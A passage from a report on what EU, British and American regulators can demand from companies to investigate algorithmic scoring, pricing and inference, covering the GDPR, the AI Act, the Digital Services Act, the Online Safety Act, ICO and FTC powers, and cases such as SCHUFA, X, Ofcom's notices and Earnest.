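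Joint responsibility makes compensation easier to claim. If several controllers took part in the same unlawful processing and bear some responsibility for the damage, the GDPR lets the injured person claim the full amount from any one of them. That firm can then recover the others' shares. The claimant doesn't have to work out how much of her loss the broker or the insurer caused, but she still has to show that the processing was unlawful and caused the loss.

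In December 2023, the Court ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another used it to make a decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave a general outline but kept the factors and their weights secret. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and gives people a right to information about the logic of such decisions. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

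SCHUFA, which knew the scoring formula, argued that only the bank had made a decision. If the Court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had nobody to ask about the formula, because the bank did not know it. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA therefore could not avoid the rules on automated decisions just because the bank sent the refusal.

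The ruling makes the scoring company answerable, but an investigator needs the lender's files to prove that the lender draws strongly on the score. If the lender refused 97% of applicants below a certain score and only 10% of otherwise similar applicants just above it, that would be strong evidence. The case would be much weaker if the score was one of twenty factors and staff often overrode it.

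The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Providers must also have written agreements with their component suppliers covering the information and technical access the providers need. Reed and colleagues want a separate category for firms that adapt a developer's model before someone else uses it, because these changes can create new risks.

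The Act would cover much of the chain behind a loan refusal, since it classes most credit scoring as high-risk. It would be less useful in a European version of the GM case, where regulators would have to rely mainly on data protection law. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, and a broker that only sells driving records is neither a provider nor a deployer of an AI system.

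### What firms need to keep, and for how long

An investigator can follow a chain only if her orders reach the intermediaries as well as the firm that made the decision. She also needs their records to fit together. For each transfer of data, a useful record of origin would contain:

- the source and the date of collection
- the consent or other legal ground for using the data
- any changes the firm made, such as filling in missing values
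- the recipient and the date of the transfer
- the version of any model that used the data

Firms also have to preserve the versions themselves, including old scoring formulas and system prompts. They can store a *hash* with each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If LexisNexis and an insurer hold the same hash for a report, the investigator knows that the insurer received the report she is reading.

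Another part of the GM case shows how easily the records needed to trace a harm can end up abroad or with a new owner. GM sent vehicles' precise locations, recorded every three seconds, to Wejo, a British company that licensed them to other firms for uses such as advertising analysis and choosing sites for shops. The programme grew to about nine million vehicles. After Wejo went bankrupt, the Texan company Jacobs bought its assets in January 2024 and signed its own agreement with GM the same day. An American investigator who wanted Wejo's old records might have needed help from British authorities or from whoever had taken over its files. But GM had to approve every firm that licensed the data from Wejo or Jacobs, so it should be able to list them.

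Companies can object that this record-keeping is expensive and threatens privacy. The privacy objection is stronger. If 10.3 million drivers each took 1,000 trips a year, storing a 200-byte entry for every trip would take about 2 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Connecting old systems and checking the entries would cost far more than storing them, especially for small firms. But a log of every trip reveals when people leave home, and a thief or a curious employee could misuse it.

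The California Attorney General accused GM of keeping driving and location data long after it needed the data for OnStar, and the FTC ordered GM to delete data it had collected without proper consent. Some of that data might help a driver prove why her premium rose. Unless someone preserves it for the litigation, the deletion order that protects her privacy could also weaken her claim for compensation.

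Firms can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. A carmaker could delete trip data quickly but keep a list of which files it sent to whom. The insurer could keep the report it used, with its pricing rules, until the time limit for a complaint has passed. Most drivers could then contest a decision without anyone storing years of their movements. An investigator still could not check whether the carmaker had recorded the braking correctly, so a regulator that suspects a recording fault has to order the carmaker to preserve a sample of raw data before the routine deletion.

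## What can European Union authorities demand to see?

A European regulator's power to order a carmaker to preserve that sample depends on which law it enforces. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities have broad powers over almost anyone who uses personal data, but no express power to order a company to keep records. The AI Act will give the national bodies that enforce it, called *market surveillance authorities*, access to training data and sometimes to source code. Those rights apply to high-risk systems, and the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit do not start until 2 December 2027. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can examine the algorithms of the largest platforms and search engines and order those companies to preserve documents.

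| Authority | Whom it can investigate | Maximum fine for refusing a binding demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (GDPR) | Anyone who decides how to use personal data, and firms that handle the data for them | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Market surveillance authority (AI Act) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Set by national law; €7.5 million or 1% for false or incomplete answers |
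| The Commission's AI Office (AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models and of some AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| European Commission (Digital Services Act) | Designated platforms and search engines | 1%, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one normally applies.

### What a data protection authority can ask for

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority order a controller, or a *processor* that handles personal data on a controller's behalf, to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. The authority can audit either of them and demand access to all the personal data and other information it needs. It can also enter premises and examine equipment, though national law may require a court's permission first. The Dutch authority's written demands, visits and on-screen checks in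 the childcare case are typical uses of such powers.

Article 58 of the GDPR doesn't mention algorithms, source code or model weights, but its phrase "any information" is broad enough to include them if a data protection authority needs them to decide whether a company used personal data lawfully. This applies whether or not the system is high-risk or counts as AI. A company can't refuse the authority on grounds of trade secrecy, but it can challenge an order in court, and member states may make special rules for material covered by professional secrecy, such as a lawyer's files.

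Unless national law lets an authority order a company to preserve records, routine deletion may destroy evidence while the authority is still drafting its questions. The Dutch authority lost some of its evidence to deletions at Toeslagen. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead, so an authority elsewhere may receive the complaints but depend on the lead authority to get the documents.

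### A trade secret and a €10 phone contract

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to know the logic of certain automated decisions, and the applicant in the SCHUFA case relied on it. An Austrian customer tried to use the same right after a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had assessed the customer automatically and found that they were not creditworthy enough.

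The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its reasoning. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided the company had already disclosed enough. The customer challenged that decision in court, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

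The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to arrive at the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that her score was 48, that the operator required 55, and that three years at her address instead of one would have given her 57.

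A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had in principle ruled out access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice rejected this because the outcome depends on the facts of each case, so a national law can't settle it in advance.

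Suppose a scoring company objects to publishing its points table because competitors could copy it and applicants could game it. The authority could read the whole table, then tell an applicant roughly how much her short time at her address and an old unpaid bill had lowered her score. That would probably let her correct an error without revealing the full table. If the table deducted points for nationality, she would have a much stronger claim to see that entry, since she might need it to prove discrimination.

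Even a full explanation covers only one person's score. An authority that has read the formula can use Article 58 to request other customers' records and check them for a fairness gap or frequent errors.

### Data sets first, source code last

*Article 74* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, remotely where appropriate. To get source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits possible with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

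This restriction should matter little in discrimination cases, where source code is seldom the best evidence. A bigger problem is that the data sets Article 74 covers come from the system's development. Suppose a vendor tested its credit model on 50,000 old applications, and a bank used the model to refuse 8,000 people last year. The test data might show that the model has a fairness gap, but not whom the bank refused or whether its staff overrode the scores. The bank has those records, but the right of full access applies only to providers, here the vendor. Article 74 also does not mention the trained model's weights.

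For this evidence, an authority has to rely on the general powers in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which lawmakers designed for products such as toys and machinery. Its Article 14 lets authorities demand documents, data and technical information about a product's compliance, including access to embedded software where they need it. They can also inspect premises unannounced, obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems. It is less clear how well they suit a credit model that runs on a vendor's server, because authorities can't buy a sample of it in a shop.

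The authority in charge depends on the sector. For a bank's credit model it is normally the national financial supervisor. For high-risk systems used in policing, migration and the courts, it is the data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

Article 77 gives a separate right to equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights. The original version, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, let them request the documentation of listed high-risk systems themselves, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority. If the documents did not show whether a system had violated someone's rights, these bodies could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

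The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, changed how equality bodies make requests in July 2026. They must now send them to the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain anything it doesn't already hold from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". Equality bodies can ask for information as well as documents, and the article no longer limits them to high-risk systems. They can still ask for a test of a high-risk system, and they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. But an equality body without such powers now depends on another authority, which may have more urgent work.

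### What can an authority demand before December 2027?

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules for hiring, credit, benefits and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

Articles 74 and 77 have applied since August 2026, but they are of limited use until the rules they were meant to enforce also apply. Suppose a market surveillance authority asks a vendor for the training data of a credit model in December 2026. The amendments postponed both the vendor's duties and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the vendor can reply that no credit model is legally high-risk yet and that it has not had to write the documentation the authority wants. The authority can't need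 the source code either, because the requirements it would help to check don't yet apply.

The vendor seems to have the better argument, because Article 74 gives an authority access only to what it needs for its tasks, and checking credit models against the high-risk requirements is not yet one of those tasks. The authority could answer that credit scoring is already on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

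What the authority can investigate now are practices that the Act already bans. Several of the bans concern inferences:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as a face, to deduce a person's race, religion or political opinions
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality over time, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages

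If an employer's video interview software appears to infer emotions, the authority can use its general powers to demand documents, data and access to the software. It can also check whether companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. An ordinary credit model would probably not be open to inspection on either ground.

Until December 2027, the data protection authority is best placed to investigate a lender. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand the applications, scores, thresholds, decisions and model versions from the lender, and the scoring formula from a credit bureau. An equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for its file on a model, but that authority is unlikely to have one if nobody has had to document the model.

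Even after that date, only the Act's bans will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then, unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that the date of the first sale counts, so a vendor that sells a model to one bank in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to others. The postponement gives vendors sixteen more months to bring such systems to market. Vendors and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a model on new data changes its design significantly.

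Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduced a model like Toeslagen's tomorrow could run it for more than three and a half years before it had to follow the high-risk rules, although the GDPR would apply from the first day.

### The AI Office's access to general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office already has stronger powers over *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the models' developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to evaluate a model itself under *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating risks on a European scale.

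Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that host it. Its evaluators may inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. They can get every level of access that the developer's employees have, and possibly more. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging. The developer then can't see which tests the evaluators run, so it is harder to prepare the model for them.

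These rules give the AI Office nearly everything that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors in 2024. But the Office may use this access only to check whether the developer has met its own duties or to investigate large-scale risks. If a recruiter's chatbot ranks women lower, the fault may be in the recruiter's instructions, so lower rankings in one product don't by themselves show that the model's developer broke the law.

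The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. Exceptions include systems provided by banks and police forces. The Office can order these companies to provide access and explanations, inspect their premises, and require them to preserve data and documents. If Google sold a recruitment tool based on Gemini, the Office would supervise Google, while a national authority would supervise the employers that used it. An investigator tracing why an applicant was rejected would need evidence from both. If an independent firm built the same tool on Gemini, a national authority would supervise that firm too.

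### The orders to X

Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a designated platform or search engine to give it access to databases and algorithms, explain them, and preserve documents. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter the company's premises, copy records, and ask staff to explain its algorithms and how it handles data. The Commission can bring in outside experts for both. It can also request information in writing under Article 67, which is how its investigation of X began in October 2023.

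X's *recommender system* chooses which posts to show each user, based largely on what it infers about their interests. On 17 January 2025 the Commission took three steps to investigate it, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system* describes:

1. It asked X for detailed internal documentation by 15 February.
2. It ordered X to preserve documents about changes to the algorithms between 17 January and 31 December 2025.
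3. It requested access to X's technical interfaces, including a commercial one, so that it could collect evidence itself.

*European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* (Armangau, 2025) reported that the interfaces would let the Commission study content moderation and how accounts go viral. The Commission could then compare X's documents with what the system did, and the preservation order barred X from discarding records of changes made during the investigation.

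The orders have not yet led to a public finding. The €120 million fine of December 2025 was for other breaches. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and that X had broken the rules on its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of the recommender system and opened a new one into Grok, the chatbot built into X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Grok case was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), and the Commission had announced no finding about the recommender system either.

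The Commission has not published what it received from X, so we cannot conclude that X withheld the evidence. The case is also harder to prove than one about a misleading checkmark, which anyone can see on the screen, because the Commission must show that X's recommender system posed a serious risk to society that X failed to assess or reduce. Such cases can still move forward. In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender system in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The case about X's recommender system has had no result almost two years after the orders.

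### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The company has until about the end of December to comply with the additional duties that come with designation.

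OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, and the Commission will be able to use its powers under Articles 69 and 72 of the Digital Services Act against the company. If the Commission suspected that ChatGPT gave worse answers to users inferred to be old or foreign, the Commission could demand the internal records of those inferences as well as the model's answers. A demand to evaluate the underlying model under the AI Act might not produce these records, because the fault could be in the product OpenAI built around the model.

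The designation may also prevent a problem that arose with X. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform. OpenAI can't leave ChatGPT out of its risk reports, because ChatGPT is the designated service, but it might still dispute which features belong to the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. The designation doesn't cover a company that uses an OpenAI model in its own hiring software.

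Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. The Commission therefore enforces both laws against ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council state that it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI refused, officials would have to request the same documents again under the other law.

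### The argument over confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to limit what they hand over. Weights and training data are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and the data may contain details about thousands of customers. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The Commission's decision on X came with instructions to store it encrypted and share it only with people who needed to know, but a committee of the US House of Representatives published it a month later.

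X has also complained about secrecy by the Commission. It argued that the Commission's file was incomplete and that the arrangements for reading it, partly in a restricted data room, were unfair. The Commission rejected these complaints. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US government applied in September 2026 to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An accused company needs to see the evidence to answer it, but some of it may contain other companies' secrets.

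The authorities argue that they can't enforce rules against a company that decides what they may see. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information "the foundation of the enforcement architecture". The Dutch childcare case shows the risk of relying on an organisation's own account.

The authorities have the stronger case on whether they should see the material at all, because the law can protect secrets by limiting further disclosure. Officials and their experts must keep the material confidential. When a developer of a general-purpose model asks to see the Commission's file, the 2026 rules generally allow only named outside lawyers and experts to read the unredacted documents, and they may not share the contents with their client. The companies' concerns about where the material is kept carry more weight, since an authority can often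 run its tests on the developer's own computers.

### Who falls outside these powers?

Of the three laws, only the GDPR applies to a data broker that just sells personal data, so only the data protection authority can demand its records. A credit bureau is easier to reach, because it answers to the same authority and will probably also be a provider of a high-risk system from December 2027.

A vendor that sells scoring software but never handles personal data is neither a controller nor a processor, so the data protection authority has to get information about the model through the lender, which may not have the source code or the test results. Once the high-risk rules apply, a market surveillance authority will be able to go directly to the vendor if the software is high-risk and not exempt because of its age.

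Many harmful inferences come from systems that are not on the high-risk list. The list covers credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, so a bank's fraud model can freeze an innocent customer's account without being high-risk. Software that sets personal prices in an online shop is not on the list either. Providers can also exempt a listed system if they decide it poses no significant risk. They must document their reasons, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that authorities may request this assessment. Systems that profile people can't be exempted this way, so most models that score applicants or claimants don't qualify.

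The patrol software that Lawrence-Archer and Naik imagined would fall outside all three laws if a police force in the EU used it. The GDPR doesn't apply because the software works with anonymised arrest statistics. The software isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list because it predicts crime by district rather than by person. The third law doesn't apply because a police force is not an online platform. An authority that wanted to know why officers kept stopping people in the same few streets would need a power under national law.

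## What can British and American regulators demand to see?

In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate such patrol software. It can demand documents and oral evidence from a police force it suspects of discrimination, whether or not the software uses personal data. Most harmful inferences involve personal data, and the Information Commissioner is the main investigator of those. The Commissioner enforces the British version of the GDPR and can fine organisations that refuse to answer. The American FTC can question most kinds of business, but it has to ask a court to force an answer. Neither the Commissioner nor the FTC has an express right to run its own tests on a company's model. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has the closest power. It can order a platform to carry out a test while Ofcom's staff watch, but only to enforce the law on online safety.

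### Why three platforms lost to Ofcom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to protect their users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content. Section 100 lets Ofcom demand "any information that they require" for its online safety work. In February 2026 Ofcom sent section 100 notices to Meta, TikTok and X, and all three companies challenged them in the High Court. The companies lost on 30 October in *R (Meta Platforms Inc) v Office of Communications*. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) describes the case as the first legal test of the power.

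The case was about content moderation. Ofcom asked for six kinds of information, including user numbers and how many British users had appealed against moderation decisions (Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026)). It also asked how many posts the platforms had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content (The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026)). None of these figures would show what a platform had inferred about anyone, but a company that wanted to keep its scores or profiles from a regulator would probably make the same arguments as Meta, TikTok and X did.

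The companies argued first that Ofcom was using its general power to get round the limits in the Act's separate rules on transparency reports. The reports that platforms must publish under those rules contain less than Ofcom was asking for, and the rules could not take effect before June 2026. The judges agreed that a public authority can't use a general power to avoid the safeguards attached to a more specific one, but they found that the two powers had different purposes. The transparency rules are about publishing information, whereas Ofcom wanted the data for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges also didn't think Parliament had meant Ofcom to do without information while it was setting up a new and ambitious scheme. As Administrative Court Blog explains, they considered the argument too weak to deserve a full hearing and refused permission for it.

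The companies' second argument was that the demands were too burdensome. X said the notice was the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and would cost millions of pounds to answer. The High Court decided that the companies had failed to show that the demands were disproportionate (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). High compliance costs are apparently not enough to defeat a demand when the company is large and the regulator can explain why it needs the data.

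TikTok also argued that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. It said Ofcom had decided by late 2024 that it wanted an in-house database, and had then looked for a legal reason to demand one. The legal test is whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that the regulator's mind was closed. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data before it had the power to get them. But Ofcom had consulted the companies and informed itself before it issued the final notices, so TikTok could show only that Ofcom had a strong preference.

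### What the ruling means for demands about inference

Section 100 covers only information Ofcom needs for online safety. Platforms often estimate users' ages to keep children away from harmful material, and an estimated age is an inference. Ofcom could probably demand the age model's error rates and the number of adults it had mistaken for children. It probably could not use section 100 to find out whether a platform shows fewer job advertisements to women than to men, because that is a question of discrimination law.

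Within those limits, the judgment should help regulators. A company can't easily argue that a duty to publish a short summary protects it from having to give the regulator the full records, and a regulator doesn't have to suspect a particular breach before asking for information. Proportionality could still be harder to show for inferences than for moderation statistics, because a demand for individual profiles intrudes on users' privacy as well as costing the company money. The ruling also interprets only the Online Safety Act, so it would guide but not decide a case about another regulator's powers. TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

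Section 100 lets Ofcom require a company to generate information it doesn't already have. This matters when a company has never calculated a fairness gap and so has no record of one. Ofcom can also demand remote access to watch a platform's algorithms operate in real time, and require the company to perform a test or demonstration. It can send notices to anyone who appears to hold the information, such as a supplier of age-estimation software. The most serious breaches of the Act can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

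Actual fines for bad answers can be much smaller. On 9 November 2026 Ofcom found that Meta had broken its duty to supply information five times when answering requests under an older law, the Communications Act 2003 (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information*, 2026). Ofcom fined it £450,000 for inaccurate information (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so it takes in the amount of the fine in less than two minutes. The finding may matter more to Meta than the fine, since Ofcom now has a documented reason to check the company's next answers against other evidence.

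### The Information Commissioner's powers

For a credit score or a recruitment model, the more useful powers are those in the Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament extended with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) now has four main tools:

- An *information notice* demands information in writing. The 2025 Act makes clear that it can also demand documents.
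- An *assessment notice* lets ICO staff enter an organisation's premises, examine its records and equipment, and watch it process personal data.
- An *approved person's report* is an investigation by an outside expert. The organisation has to commission it and pay for it, as the government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet* explains.
- An *interview notice* requires an individual to attend and answer questions.

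The reports and interview notices became available on 5 February 2026, and the change to information notices took effect in August 2025 (Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). The ICO could already interview staff during an inspection under an assessment notice. It can now also summon people for interview without an inspection, including former employees of an organisation it suspects of breaking the law. In the Dutch childcare case, staff statements helped establish how officials had used the risk scores, and former staff may be freer to discuss such practices.

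The ICO has no right to run a company's model itself, and the reports by outside experts could do most to make up for that. Clifford Chance's *UK ICO consults on new data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025) describes the approved persons who write them as expert firms, and the law firm Kingsley Napley compares their work to the "skilled person reviews" that Britain's financial regulator already orders. If the ICO suspected that a lender's model used postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, the expert could run past applications through the model with and without the postcode and compare the results. The ICO would have to word the task carefully, because a firm asked to review the lender's policies might never test the model.

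An information notice can also go to more parties than a demand under Article 58 of the GDPR. When the ICO investigates a suspected breach, it can send one to anyone, so it can ask a vendor that never sees an applicant's data for the test results of the lender's model. It can't inspect the vendor's premises, because assessment notices apply only to controllers and processors.

Refusing an information or assessment notice can lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO can also ask a court to order the recipient to answer an information notice. Once a notice has arrived, destroying or falsifying material to keep it from the ICO is a criminal offence. This partly fills the gap that routine deletion leaves in the GDPR, but the offence does not cover a company that deleted its old scores before the notice arrived.

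It is uncertain how often the ICO will use the new tools. It published draft guidance on them in October 2025, and said in *One year on* (2026) that it would normally publish guidance before using a new power but would not wait in the most serious cases. The 2025 Act also abolishes the post of Information Commissioner and transfers its functions to a new body, the Information Commission.

### The FTC's studies and its investigations

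The FTC can issue a *study order* or a *civil investigative demand*. Both may require companies to produce much the same documents, but they serve different purposes. A study order, issued under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, requires written answers to specific questions, and the FTC can use it to examine a whole market without suspecting anyone of an offence. The FTC uses a civil investigative demand to investigate possible unfair or deceptive practices. It can require documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the agency can serve one on a company outside the reach of any American court.

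A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel either kind of demand. If it still refuses, the FTC has to go to a federal court. Study orders also carry a penalty of less than $1,000 a day, starting thirty days after the FTC sends a notice of default, so an airline could ignore an order for a year and owe less than $365,000. Companies comply because they could face a court order, and defying one is contempt.

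Answers to a study can inform the public, Congress or a later investigation, but they don't by themselves stop a practice or pay anyone back. To do either, the FTC needs reason to believe that a particular company has broken the law, and must then issue a complaint and prove its case or reach a settlement. The FTC took this route against General Motors and in the cases where it made companies delete their models.

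### The personalised pricing inquiry

*Personalised pricing* means charging people different prices for the same thing because of what a company knows or infers about them. An online shop might estimate how much a customer is willing to pay, or whether she is likely to compare prices elsewhere. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they use the practice: three airlines (Delta, United and JetBlue), two ride-hailing firms (Uber and Lyft), two delivery firms (DoorDash and Instacart) and two retailers (Target and Walmart).

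The companies must describe the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set or adjust prices. The FTC wants to know whether prices vary with a customer's personal data or loyalty scheme membership. Firms that use gig workers must also explain how they calculate pay. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC suspects some formulas take account of drivers' phone use and the pay they have accepted before. British Uber drivers had similar suspicions, but could not confirm or rule them out after two years of work on their own payment records. Uber can settle the question if it answers fully and lists the model's inputs.

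Each company has 45 days from receiving its order, so the answers are due from about mid-December 2026. The FTC has not said when it will publish anything.

An experiment on Instacart shows why an investigator needs to see more than prices. Consumer Reports and two other groups had volunteers shop for identical baskets of groceries at the same time, and analysed the results from 193 volunteers. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. Instacart said that it had assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data. The volunteers' results are consistent with both that explanation and personalised pricing.

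The FTC could use the records of who was in which group to decide between the two. If Instacart had randomly put half of its customers in a high-price group, about 48% to 52% of any 2,000 frequent shoppers should be in that group. If 58% were, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the FTC would have good reason to ask what else had influenced the assignment.

### What the FTC asked for in 2024

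An earlier study gives a better idea of how detailed these orders can be. In July 2024 the FTC questioned eight firms that sold pricing tools or advice, among them McKinsey, Accenture and Revionics. For each tool, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* demanded:

- the type of model and every source of its data, with the contracts and the prices paid for outside data
- a map of all the data fields, showing who supplied each one, how the firm had altered it, and what the tool did when a value was missing
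- the procedures for testing the model, how it had changed, and how often the firm retrained it
- a list of customers, and any analysis of the tool's effect on prices

A firm that lacked some of the information had 14 days to tell the FTC who held it. An investigator tracing data through a chain of companies could use almost the same instruction. A company official also had to swear to the answers. The order required descriptions and documents, but it did not let the FTC run a tool on test customers.

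The FTC released preliminary findings in January 2025, days before its chair, Lina Khan, left. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, closed the study. The FTC now says that it learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from these "middlemen" and has therefore gone to the companies that set prices. This criticism is partly fair, because a vendor can show what its tool can do, but the retailer decides whether to switch a feature on. Still, in its 2024 order the FTC asked the vendors to identify their customers and provide evidence of the tools' effects, so it would have learned which retailers to question next. The retailers in the new study may not know how their vendors' models work. To trace a price from the data to the shopper, the FTC would need answers from both vendors and retailers.

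### Could the FTC act on what it finds?

Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing. In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which the practice would probably be unlawful where customers expect a uniform price and the seller doesn't tell them otherwise. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) would have sellers disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it, and the types of data behind it. The FTC accepts that insurance and credit prices have to vary from person to person.

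If the study showed that a retailer was secretly charging some shoppers more, the FTC could open a case against it. The FTC can also study the pricing of airlines such as Delta, but it would have to leave any case against them to the Department of Transportation, because the FTC Act exempts airlines from the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC's powers don't extend to banks, so banking supervisors oversee banks' credit models.

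States have gone further on prices. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data. Maryland's ban on using personal data to raise food prices took effect in October 2026, and New Jersey passed its own ban for groceries in July, according to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). In January 2026, California's attorney general wrote to companies asking how they use personal information to set prices and what pricing experiments they have run (*Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). The question about experiments is useful because a company that has tested a pricing model usually has a comparison between customers who got the model's price and those who did not.

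### The Massachusetts case against Earnest

State authorities can also resolve cases without an AI law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. Earnest's underwriting model used the *cohort default rate* of the applicant's college, which is the share of the college's recent borrowers who have defaulted on federal student loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit record could get different results because of how other people from their colleges had repaid their loans.

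The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The default rate does not record applicants' race, but it can act as a proxy for race because colleges differ in racial make-up. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained models on inconsistent decisions by its staff, had not tested the models for unequal effects, and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for a refusal. Another rule automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, the permit for permanent residence.

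Different parts of this case need different evidence. An investigator can find the green card rule and the default rate in the model's code or documentation. She can show that a reason for refusal was inaccurate by comparing the letter with the model's output for that person. To test the allegation about race, she needs the results of many applications and usually estimates of the applicants' ethnicity.

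Earnest had to introduce written controls on its models, test them for discrimination and report to the attorney general on its compliance. It settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The attorney general relied on the state's consumer protection law and on laws against discrimination in lending. Those laws had given her office the authority to demand the evidence years before most legislators thought about AI.

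The federal government has meanwhile become less likely to bring such a case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, the American term for indirect discrimination. A lender whose decisions have a disparate impact can still break state law, so the state's powers to investigate matter more.

### California's rules on automated decisions

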